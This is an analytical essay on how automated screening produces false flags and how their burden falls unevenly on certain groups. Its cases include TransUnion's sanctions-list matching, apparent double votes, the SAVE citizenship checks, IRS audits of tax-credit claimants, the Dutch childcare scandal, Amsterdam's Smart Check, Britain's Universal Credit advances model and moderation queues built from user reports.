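In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, and was told that his name was on the government's "terrorist list". The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021) reports that his name was similar, but not identical, to a name on the list. The alert came from TransUnion, a credit agency. According to Constitutional Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Class-Action Suits Under FCRA*, the company compared only customers' first and last names with a US Treasury sanctions list. If both names agreed, it marked the customer's credit report as a "potential match".

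TransUnion checked only first and last names, so every customer who shared both with a listed person got an alert. If 500 customers shared those names, it would flag all 500. Also requiring the same date of birth would have reduced the expected number of false flags to 0.025.

Ramirez led a class action for 8,185 people with these alerts in their files, arguing that TransUnion had failed to use reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeal court cut to about $40 million. In June 2021, in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue for damages. TransUnion had sent alerts about 1,853 of them to third parties in the seven months the case covered. The Court found that the other 6,332 had not shown a concrete harm, as Crowell & Moring's *US Supreme Court Reverses Class Action Award Against TransUnion*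 explains. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the company's misconduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

The ruling was about who could sue, so it did not endorse matching on names alone. But the error burden would include all 8,185 false flags, and the ruling left some of them out. The majority's distinction makes some sense, since a flag that nobody outside the company has seen has not yet stopped anyone from buying a car. Still, the people left out had much the same alert as Ramirez, and theirs had just not been sent to a lender in those seven months.

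### Three million apparent double votes

Checking dates of birth would have prevented nearly all of TransUnion's false matches, but it is much less effective when millions of people are compared with one another. In the 2012 presidential election, about three million pairs of vote records shared a first name, a last name and a date of birth. Goel and colleagues set out to estimate how many of these pairs came from one person voting twice.

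They took each combination of first name, last name and birth year, counted the pairs of votes with the same birthday, and subtracted the number they expected by chance:

estimated double votes = (M − P × s) ÷ (1 − s)

M is the number of pairs that share a birthday. P is the number of possible pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n votes because the software compares a list with itself. s is the chance that two different people with the same name and birth year share a birthday. Suppose 100 votes are recorded under one name and birth year. They form 4,950 pairs, and if birthdays were spread evenly, about 13.6 of those pairs would share one by chance. If 15 pairs actually share a birthday, the estimate is about 1.4 double votes. Dividing by 1 − s makes a small correction, needed because two votes cast by the same person cannot also be a chance match between different people.

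Birthdays are not spread evenly, so the researchers estimated s from the records. More people are born on weekdays than at weekends, women called June are often born in June, and many Josefinas are born on 19 March, their name day. Allowing for these patterns lowered the estimate by about a quarter. An earlier method, by Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt, gives about ten times as many double votes on the same records, mainly because it ignores changing fashions in names, which make people with the same name more likely to be the same age.

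The researchers started with a commercial file of 126 million vote records. They excluded records with first-of-the-month birthdays and seven states with unreliable data, which left 104 million records and 763,133 matching pairs. They estimated that only about 21,700 of the pairs were double votes and that the rest, about 97%, were two different people. Scaling up to the whole country gives about 33,000 double votes, or one for every 4,000 voters.

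Even that is probably too high, because clerks sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004, but his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book next to his old registration instead of her own. When the researchers checked poll books in 47 Philadelphia precincts, about 1% of the registrations that nobody had used to vote had an electronic record of a vote. If that rate held nationally, there would be only about 10,000 double votes. A rate of 1.3% could explain nearly all of the estimated double votes.

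### What cancelling registrations would do

The same study tested a proposed remedy, canceling the older of two matching registrations. Its data came from the Interstate Crosscheck Program, a group of states that compared their voter rolls. Iowa gave the researchers its 2012 list of 100,140 matching pairs and indicated whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers agreed. At least one number was missing for 65% of the pairs, and the table covers the rest.

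| | Digits agree | Digits differ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of registrations | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older registration used | 2,542 | 1,678 |

When the digits match, the two registrations almost certainly belong to one person. Cancelling the older one would have prevented at most 7 double votes and put 2,542 legitimate votes at risk, more than 300 for every double vote prevented. In the 2014 data, the figures were 9 and 2,018, or about 220 to one.

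The software had correctly matched these 2,542 people, so better matching would not have helped them. The error was assuming that they had abandoned their older registration. Someone who moves to another state and later returns may use the older registration again.

Indiana's law was looser. It told officials to cancel an older Indiana registration if the name and date of birth matched, even if the digits did not. Applied to all the pairs in the table, that rule would also have affected the people in the second column, who are different voters. In total, it would have put about 5,700 legitimate votes at risk, or roughly 800 for each double vote. Iowa's pairs are not a random sample of the country, but even if double voting were ten times as common, cancelling only where the digits agree would put about 36 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote.

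### Citizenship records that go out of date

Since 2025, many states have checked their voter rolls with a federal system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). US Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. Before then, officials used it mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits, and they had to enter each person's immigration number and pay for every search. After an executive order by President Trump in March 2025, the agency made searches free, added Social Security data and let states upload entire voter rolls.

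ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) report that SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in Social Security records and, if those show a noncitizen, the department searches its other databases. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and the citizenship entry in their record may never change. The department may hold proof that a person has since become a citizen but fail to find it, because some of its best records are searchable only by immigration number, which voter rolls do not contain.

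A voter is therefore wrongly flagged in this way only if an old record lists them as a noncitizen, nobody has updated it, and a second search misses the newer record. People born in the United States rarely have such a record, so nearly all the risk falls on naturalised citizens, though some people born abroad to American parents are also at risk. The Brennan Center for Justice quotes a 2018 finding by the US Commission on Civil Rights that SAVE did not cover everyone in either group.

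An error rate averaged over all voters hides how the errors are concentrated among naturalised voters. Suppose a state has ten million voters, one million of them naturalised. If 1% of the naturalised voters have an outdated entry and the second search misses a tenth of those, SAVE wrongly flags 1,000 people. The error rate is one in 10,000 across all voters, but one in 1,000 among naturalised voters, who bear all the errors.

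### How many flags were wrong

Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*, reports on a December 2026 study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. The study found that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and that 22% of those flagged were citizens. That is 18 flags per 100,000 voters checked, about 4 of them wrong. The centre thinks the true number of wrong flags is probably higher.

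| Place | Voters flagged | Result of later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | nearly 600 were citizens |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 were citizens, 14 had said they were not, 58 unresolved |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | state withdrew 558 flags |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | state withdrew 41 flags |

The true number of wrong flags is uncertain. In Denton County, 12 of 84 flags were known to be wrong, or 14%, but the figure would be 83% if all 58 unresolved voters were citizens. Counties often learn that a voter is a citizen only when the voter answers a letter, and people who never reply are not counted as errors.

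Texas sent its list to counties in October 2025, and voters had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. The state had not first checked the files of its driver's licence department, which keeps copies of citizenship documents. It completed that check in June 2026, according to The Fulcrum's *Texas Confirms Some Flagged As Potential Noncitizens on Voter Rolls Had Provided DPS Proof*, and then told counties to reinstate voters who had already shown proof. Contreras (2026), in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*, reports that by that September nearly 600 people had been confirmed as citizens and 117 had been referred for investigation. That leaves about 2,000 in neither group.

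Missouri acted faster, telling counties to suspend flagged voters before anyone had confirmed the results. In Boone County, the second person on the list was a man the county clerk's staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony. SAVE gained access to passport records between the first search and a later one, and in January 2026 the state sent out much shorter lists.

Missouri searched only about 6,000 voters it had some reason to suspect, while Texas searched all 18 million of its voters. A pool with a higher share of real targets should normally produce a higher share of correct flags. But if the reasons for suspicion mostly pick out immigrants, the smaller pool will also have a much higher share of people with outdated records. That may be why St. Louis County dropped 81% of its flags and Texas about 22%, although the two states checked their flags in different ways and at different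 times.

### The government's account

Brian Broderick, who leads the division that runs SAVE, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that the system cannot always find the latest information about people born abroad. He denied that the agency had been reckless or had failed to test the system, and said states must decide what to do when SAVE cannot confirm someone's citizenship.

This is a reasonable defence of a tool whose flags only prompt further checks. It is less convincing here because Broderick himself has said that the department also refers flagged people for possible criminal investigation. Some of those referred were flagged correctly, including people whom election staff registered by mistake even though they had stated on their forms that they were not citizens.

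Texas officials have mostly defended the results. The state's elections director said that most of SAVE's data agreed with the driver's licence records, which fits the published count. But Contreras (2026), in *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool*, reports that the secretary of state, who had earlier praised SAVE, wrote to the agency in April 2026 asking it to use the most accurate data. She had received no reply by July.

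The agency's own accuracy figure measures how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and that the department lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The 98% figure cannot mean that SAVE wrongly flags 2% of citizens on voter rolls. FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that 49.5 million registrations had been checked by early 2026. Two percent of those would be nearly a million people, but the department had referred about 10,000.

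The administration has also announced far larger totals, claiming to have found 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of four states. It later indicated to those states that the data was preliminary, according to *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026). Texas similarly announced in 2019 that it had 95,000 possible noncitizens on its rolls. Many turned out to be naturalised citizens with outdated records, and the state settled a lawsuit over the list (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

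In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded system for violating privacy and voting rights. In July another judge ordered the department to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement.

### Changing the fields, the records or the list

Matching on extra fields as well as the name is the best remedy for shared names. In the two invented communities, requiring the same date of birth removes almost every false match and loses only those listed people whose date is missing or wrong. Halving the watchlist removes only half of the false matches, leaving 2,500 in the community with few distinct names, and drops 50 of the 100 people the operator wanted to find. An operator can keep entries with no date of birth by matching them on name alone, but those entries will then produce most of the remaining false flags.

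Matching on more fields does not help a naturalised citizen whom SAVE has correctly identified but whose record is outdated. Newer records do help, as the passport data showed in Missouri, and using them should cause the screener to miss very few real noncitizens. However, the software will wrongly clear a noncitizen if it links them to a newer record that belongs to someone else, such as the naturalisation papers of a person with the same name and date of birth.

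Utah reduced the number of people it sent to SAVE by first comparing its two million voters with driver's licence records, which left 71,314 whose citizenship was unclear. SAVE reduced that number to 8,836, and a review by election staff reduced it to 486. The state wrote to all 486, received 52 replies, and confirmed one noncitizen, who had not voted. This approach would miss a noncitizen whose licence record wrongly showed citizenship, and most of the 486 never replied. But Utah used SAVE mainly to confirm that people were citizens, which the Bipartisan Policy Center thinks SAVE does well.

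For the longer term, the centre suggests that Congress adapt a different system, which the Social Security Administration created in 2004 to verify new voters' details. The system does not currently check citizenship, but the centre thinks it could be more accurate than SAVE. However, the Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project* describes a letter in which the Social Security Administration confirmed that its data are not reliable for checking citizenship. Unless the agency updates its old entries, the adapted system could wrongly flag many of the same naturalised citizens.

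## Fraud and tax screening of people who claim benefits

Before 2025, SAVE mostly handled benefit claims. These are easy to screen because the agency that pays them already has a file on each claimant and can withhold the money until it has checked the claim. But a screener of claims can only flag people who claim, so people who have never needed a benefit are not at risk of being flagged, even if they evade tax.

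An agency also tends to know most about the people who depend on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses custody rulings, birth records and lists of prisoners to check parents who claim tax credits. Few outside records exist for a small business's cash takings, and a complicated return takes a skilled examiner many hours to audit. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* cites a finding that audit rates for millionaires fell by 61% between 2010 and 2018.

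### Auditing low earners by post

The earned income tax credit tops up the pay of low and middle earners, and is the largest cash-based safety net programme in the United States. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children, and about 19% of taxpayers claimed it. The IRS audited 1.4% of their returns, compared with 0.3% of everybody else's. The difference goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement.

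The IRS conducts 94% of these audits by post. It writes to the claimant asking for proof, for example that a child lived with them for more than half the year. If it receives no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the claim. About two-thirds of the audits begin before the IRS has paid the refund, which it then freezes. A family that is entitled to the credit therefore has to wait for the money, and can lose it if they don't produce the right papers in time.

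### Estimating a racial gap without records of race

Elzayn and colleagues, a team from several universities, the IRS and the Treasury, wanted to know whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014, with about 780,000 audits, but neither they nor the IRS knew any taxpayer's race.

For each tax return, the researchers used the filer's first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, to estimate the probability that the filer was Black. They applied Bayes' rule, assuming that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, so they also tried other methods, including one that used only the neighbourhood, and got similar results.

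They then used these probabilities to calculate audit rates in two ways. The first divides each return between the groups, so a return with a 70% probability of coming from a Black taxpayer counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer's return and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer's. This method tends to make the gap look too small. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black filers and 1% of others, and half the people with a certain kind of name and address are Black. The audit rate among those people is 2%, and the method assigns that 2% to both groups.

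The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and takes the difference between the two ends of the line as the racial gap. This can overstate the gap. If people with the most distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods have lower incomes, and the IRS audits low earners more, the estimated racial gap will include some of the effect of income.

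The team matched 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to check whether the two methods erred in opposite directions. They did, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The first method gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Based on both methods, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

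Part of the disparity arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more often. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. In the researchers' preferred calculation, this gap accounts for at least 70% of the disparity, and the higher rate of claiming accounts for about 20%. Other reasonable calculations attribute 32% to 83% of the disparity to the gap among claimants. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the disparity was much smaller, at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

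These figures measure how often the IRS examines people, not how often it is wrong about them. The higher rate for Black claimants might reflect more or larger mistakes on their returns.

### Replaying the selection on random audits

Ordinary audits cannot answer that question because they provide no data on the returns the IRS did not audit. But the agency also audits a small random sample of returns each year, checking each one almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and first compared claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. At every level of underpayment, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants.

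The researchers then simulated audits of the credit claimants in the random sample, for whom they knew the tax really owed. They ranked the returns by four rules, selected the top 1.45% under each rule, and weighted the results to represent all claimants. Two rules used the true amounts, which no real agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from a model trained on information like that available to the IRS. The table uses the first method of estimating rates by race.

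| Returns chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

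The gap reverses when the aim changes from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax, because Black and non-Black claimants tend to make different kinds of mistake. About 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, usually a child, compared with 16% of others. The researchers suggest that family structure is one reason, because an unmarried partner who helps to support a child often cannot claim that child. The largest underpayments mostly come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. A screener that targets only overclaimed credits ranks them too low, because a credit has a maximum value and hidden income does not.

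The details of the real selection system are confidential, so the researchers could not rerun it. But official documents describe the main programme for auditing claimants as a search for people who do not qualify for credits, and the second row of the table is close to the first. Together, these are good evidence that the choice of target causes much of the gap. The IRS makes that choice, since Congress doesn't require it to put overclaimed credits first.

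The target explains only part of the gap in audit rates. Even a perfect search for the largest overclaims would audit Black claimants less often than the IRS does, and the rest of the gap seems to come partly from prediction errors. The IRS's indicator for children whom a taxpayer may not claim wrongly marked about 5% of Black claimants whose children did qualify, compared with 3% of others. Birth records may contribute, since they lacked the father's details for 54% of Black claimants' returns and 37% of others'. Without those details, the records don't link a father to his child. The researchers' own credit model performed about as well without six features that varied strongly with race, and the gap shrank considerably.

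### Any underpayment, or how much

An agency can also predict whether a return contains any underpayment (classification) or how large the underpayment is (regression). Suppose one kind of return has an 80% chance of a $600 underpayment and another has a 30% chance of a $20,000 underpayment. Classification ranks the first kind higher, so a thousand audits find 800 underpayments totaling $480,000. Regression ranks the second kind higher, so a thousand audits find 300 underpayments totaling $6 million.

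Low earners with simple returns often have little income to hide, but they can make small mistakes about a credit. The IRS has historically selected some of its audits by classification, which predicts whether a return is wrong. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) examined that part of the selection in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* and found that predicting the amount of unpaid tax instead would move audits towards people with high incomes and bring in more money.

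Regression may also mean auditing more people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, 700 of the thousand people audited under regression owed nothing more, compared with 200 under classification. An agency that wants to avoid disturbing honest taxpayers therefore has a reason to use classification, which predicts whether there is any error, even if this leads it to audit poorer people.

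Predicting whether a claimant made an error, instead of how large the error was, has no consistent effect on the racial gap in audit rates. Elzayn and colleagues trained models to predict whether a claimant's error exceeded $100. Compared with predicting the amount, this raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when error meant all unpaid tax, but lowered it when error meant overclaimed credits. The gap therefore depends more on what the agency counts as an error than on whether it predicts the error's presence or size.

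### The price of an audit

Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants. Under a rule aimed at all unpaid tax, claimants with substantial business income would make up 93% of the audits instead of 3%, and the average cost per audit would rise from roughly $33 to $345. Elzayn and colleagues point out that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, which is true if the number of audits stays the same.

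An agency with a fixed budget, however, finds more with the cheaper rule. Based on the averages from the two prediction models, it finds about $180 of overclaimed credits and other errors for each dollar it spends on examiners under that rule, and about $30 of unpaid tax under the more expensive one. A short-staffed agency that tries to recover as much as it can per dollar will therefore keep auditing poor people by mail. Some of the money it recovers may belong to the claimants, because people who don't answer the letter can still qualify for the credit. Black taxpayers are also less likely to answer.

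After the researchers first released their findings in early 2023, the IRS acknowledged that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September, its commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits of the earned income tax credit and several other credits. The agency also planned to study whether it could check more business income and deductions by mail, which would lower the cost of these more expensive audits.

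Reducing the number of audits will help the people who would have been audited, but it won't by itself make audit rates more equal. If the IRS had halved its audits of claimants in 2014 without changing how it chose them, Black claimants would still have been almost three times as likely as others to be audited.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax office also pays a benefit that helps working parents with childcare costs. From about 2005 to 2019, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded that they repay far more than they owed. Many fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

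The algorithm did only part of the damage, though people often describe this as a disaster caused by an algorithm. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax office began using a risk model in 2013. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores.

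One of the model's features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax office did not need this information to assess risk and that using it was discriminatory. The authority later fined the office €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data, including keeping records of about 1.4 million people's second nationality years after it should have deleted them. Everyone in the pool was a parent who needed help with childcare, and the model made foreign parents more likely to be checked than otherwise similar Dutch parents.

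How much a parent could lose from a check depended on how the tax office applied the law. For example, a parent who had received €9,000 in a year but could not prove having paid €300 of the family's own share of the childcare bill would have to repay the whole €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

Officials added to the harm by refusing affordable repayment plans to parents they judged, often on thin evidence, to have acted with intent or gross negligence. They also investigated whole groups without the model. In a case that helped to expose the scandal, they stopped payments to hundreds of parents because the parents used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven.

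The model and the law would each have done a different harm alone. If checks had been random and the law unchanged, families would still have faced ruin over small errors, but nationality would not have affected their chance of selection. Foreign parents would still have had to send in their papers more often if the model had stayed the same and the law had recovered only what a parent really owed. Removing nationality from the model was right, but it could not have helped families that had already received the bill.

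### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a screener that avoided these mistakes. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city's model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that an investigator should review before the city paid anything. It used 15 features, including assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality, sex or age.

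The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it for bias. Although the model had no information about nationality, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Other features can carry much the same information, as they do in the IRS's selection system, which has no record of race.

To reduce the model's bias, the team reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. It gave less weight to cases in which an applicant with a non-Western migration background had made a significant error, and more to such cases among applicants with a Western background. Suppose investigators had found errors in 40 of 100 past cases from one group. If each of those 40 counts as three-quarters of a case, the model learns from the equivalent of 30 errors and 60 correct applications, and the apparent error rate falls from 40% to 33%. After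 reweighting, the model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the historical data.

In 2023 the city tried the new version on roughly 1,600 real applications over about three months. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It also flagged more applications than the city's caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the ones with problems. The trial produced neither the fewer nor the fairer investigations the city had hoped for, and the city ended the project late that year.

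A likely reason for the reversal is that the population had changed. The training cases were people somebody had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. Weights that balance errors in one population may not balance them in another. Some groups among the 1,600 applications were also small enough that chance could have affected the comparison.

The reweighting worked on the data the team had, and the pilot was worth running because it showed the team things it could not have learned from those data. Representatives of welfare recipients had objected to the project from the start, asking why the city treated recipients as suspects at all. Equal error rates would not have resolved this objection, because the city would still have screened every welfare applicant and nobody else.

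### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment may ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests with a model and sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model scores about a million people a year.

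The DWP published its first full fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), after years of pressure from campaigners. The assessment covers the year to March 2025 and compares groups by how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused to pay. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

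| Group, and whom it is compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34, with 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54, with 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65, with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, with single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness, with no illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

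The department treats it as a good sign if both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. By that test, the model does well for couples and people with an illness, but badly for non-UK nationals and people over 44. The department promised to retrain it.

This test is too easy to pass because it compares only the direction of the two figures. A referred couple was only about a quarter as likely to be refused as a referred single person, so the model seems to refer far too many couples for the amount of fraud staff find among them. Precision was almost the same for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. But non-UK nationals were referred more than twice as often per request, so legitimate claimants among them were also wrongly referred more than twice as often.

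The assessment does not report what share of the model's referrals were correct, but its other figures give a rough upper limit. Fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances, or 7.5%. Requests that the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random comparison sample. If that sample resembles all requests, and fraud makes up no larger a share of requests than of the money paid, then at most about 22% of the referrals were correct, and at least about 78% concerned people who were entitled to the money. On the same assumptions, legitimate claimants aged 55 to 65 were about three times as likely to be wrongly referred as those aged 35 to 44.

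The department argues that the model causes little harm and that the alternatives are worse. It says a person always makes the decision, without knowing whether the model or a random draw selected the case. Requests that staff approve after a referral take a median of one day longer than those with no check. The department says checking every claimant's evidence would delay everybody. It also says that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a group's high referral rate doesn't show that its members commit more fraud.

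The short delay is the best part of this defence. A wrongful referral that delays someone by a day is far less serious than a Dutch demand to repay a year's childcare money. But we can't tell from a median how long the longest waits were, and somebody asking for an advance may have nothing to live on while they wait. The fraudsters' lies are a weaker excuse, because real foreign nationals still face the extra checks when criminals pose as foreign nationals.

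The model's benefits are also modest. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official to MPs, says the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. The department attributes a much larger fall in fraud to its controls as a whole. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, says the savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate.

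The department assured the watchdog for European citizens' rights in Britain that nationality is not one of the model's risk factors. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the watchdog was satisfied and took no further action. Leaving nationality out rules out the most direct form of the Dutch mistake, but it does not explain why the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Amsterdam's first model showed how such a gap can arise without nationality as a feature.

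Nobody outside the department can check the results by race or sex, because too few of the people referred answered its optional equality questions. The department won't publish comparisons when fewer than 70% have answered. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, warned that this may create systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The American tax study had no answers about race but still put useful limits on the racial gap, which suggests a way round the problem.

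The department sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was extending the approach to existing Universal Credit claims by testing a model to select which ones to review, again with staff making every decision. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims such models had sent for investigation since 2023, and for the results broken down by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use them to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures for any group.

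## Moderation queues built from user reports and language filters

A benefits agency chooses which claims to check, but on a social media platform other users do much of the choosing, because reporting a post can put it in front of a moderator. People whose posts attract many reports will therefore lose more posts by mistake, even if moderators treat everybody alike.

### How a post reaches a moderator

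*Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes Reddit's moderation queue, which holds posts that users have reported, posts that match rules the community has written, and posts that the site's spam detection has flagged.

Facebook uses a similar mix, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a policy, and can remove it, show it to fewer people or send it to a moderator. Matching software compares posts with text, images and videos that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and usually removes any copies. Users also report posts. Software then puts the most severe, fastest-spreading and most likely violations at the front of the queue.

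User reports, classifiers and matching each put different people at risk of being wrongly flagged. A post is reported only if a viewer objects to it, so the risk depends on the audience. A classifier scores posts whether or not anyone objects, but some classifiers work only in certain languages. Matching checks posts against a list, which puts at risk the people who share whatever is on it, and one wrong entry can remove every copy of a harmless picture.

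The share of removals made by software varies with the offence. In the European Union in the first half of 2025, automation made 99% of Facebook's removals for spam and 94% for nudity, but 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Moderators decided the rest, although software may have flagged some of those posts for them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company now relies more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. That should reduce mistakes by software, but it gives more influence to the people who report posts.

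### Five times as many reports

Suppose two communities each have 10,000 members, who each publish 100 posts a year. In each community, one post in 100 breaks the rules. Users report 1% of the first community's harmless posts and 10% of its rule-breaking ones. They report the second community's posts five times as often, at 5% and 50%. Moderators wrongly remove 5% of the harmless posts they review and correctly remove 90% of the rule-breaking ones, whoever wrote them.

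| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts reviewed | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| Rule-breaking posts reviewed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 495 | 2,475 |
| Correct removals | 900 | 4,500 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 9,100 | 5,500 |
| Wrongful removals per 1,000 members | 50 | 248 |

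The second community has five times as many wrongful removals per member. This matches the error-burden formula, with reviews in place of scans. Precision is 65% in both communities, just as it was equal for groups A and B. Anyone who judged the communities by their removal totals would conclude that the second breaks the rules five times as often.

Penalties that build up widen the gap. If errors are independent, about 1 in 1,000 members of the first community has two or more posts wrongly removed in a year, compared with 26 in 1,000 of the second. A platform that restricts accounts after a second offence would punish about 22 times as many blameless people in the second community.

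However, moderators also leave up fewer of the second community's rule-breaking posts. Whether this benefits its members depends on whether those posts attack them or other people.

### Who reports whom

Reporting rates can differ this much in practice, at least between platforms. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that EU users report about five times as much illegal content per user on X as on Instagram.

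Loyalty is one reason that user reports differ between communities. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments in which people read invented comment threads and flagged whatever they would normally report. In the first, 316 Democrats and Republicans saw 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments about one of the two parties. Across the experiments, participants flagged about half of the abusive comments, but were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side than abuse of the other.

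These biases roughly cancel out if the two sides are the same size and equally abusive, but not if one side is a small minority. If the majority makes up nine-tenths of the audience, everybody sees the same posts, and the bias is 63%, the minority's abusive posts will attract about 1.5 times as many reports as the majority's. A fivefold difference would need an additional cause, such as a much larger hostile audience or an organised campaign.

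*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites research on such campaigns, in which people report sex workers and LGBTQ+ creators in large numbers to get them silenced or banned. In the example, suppose the second community receives as many reports as before, but all the extra ones concern harmless posts. Wrongful removals rise slightly, to 2,675, while correct removals fall to 900. Precision drops to 25%, so a platform could detect this kind of campaign by checking how often reports against each community turn out to be right. The same check would not detect an honest fivefold increase in reporting.

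Reviewing each post only once helps a little. When several people notify Facebook that the same post is illegal, it applies the first human decision to the duplicate notices. A thousand complaints about one post then give moderators only one chance to make a mistake, but this doesn't help when each complaint is about a different post.

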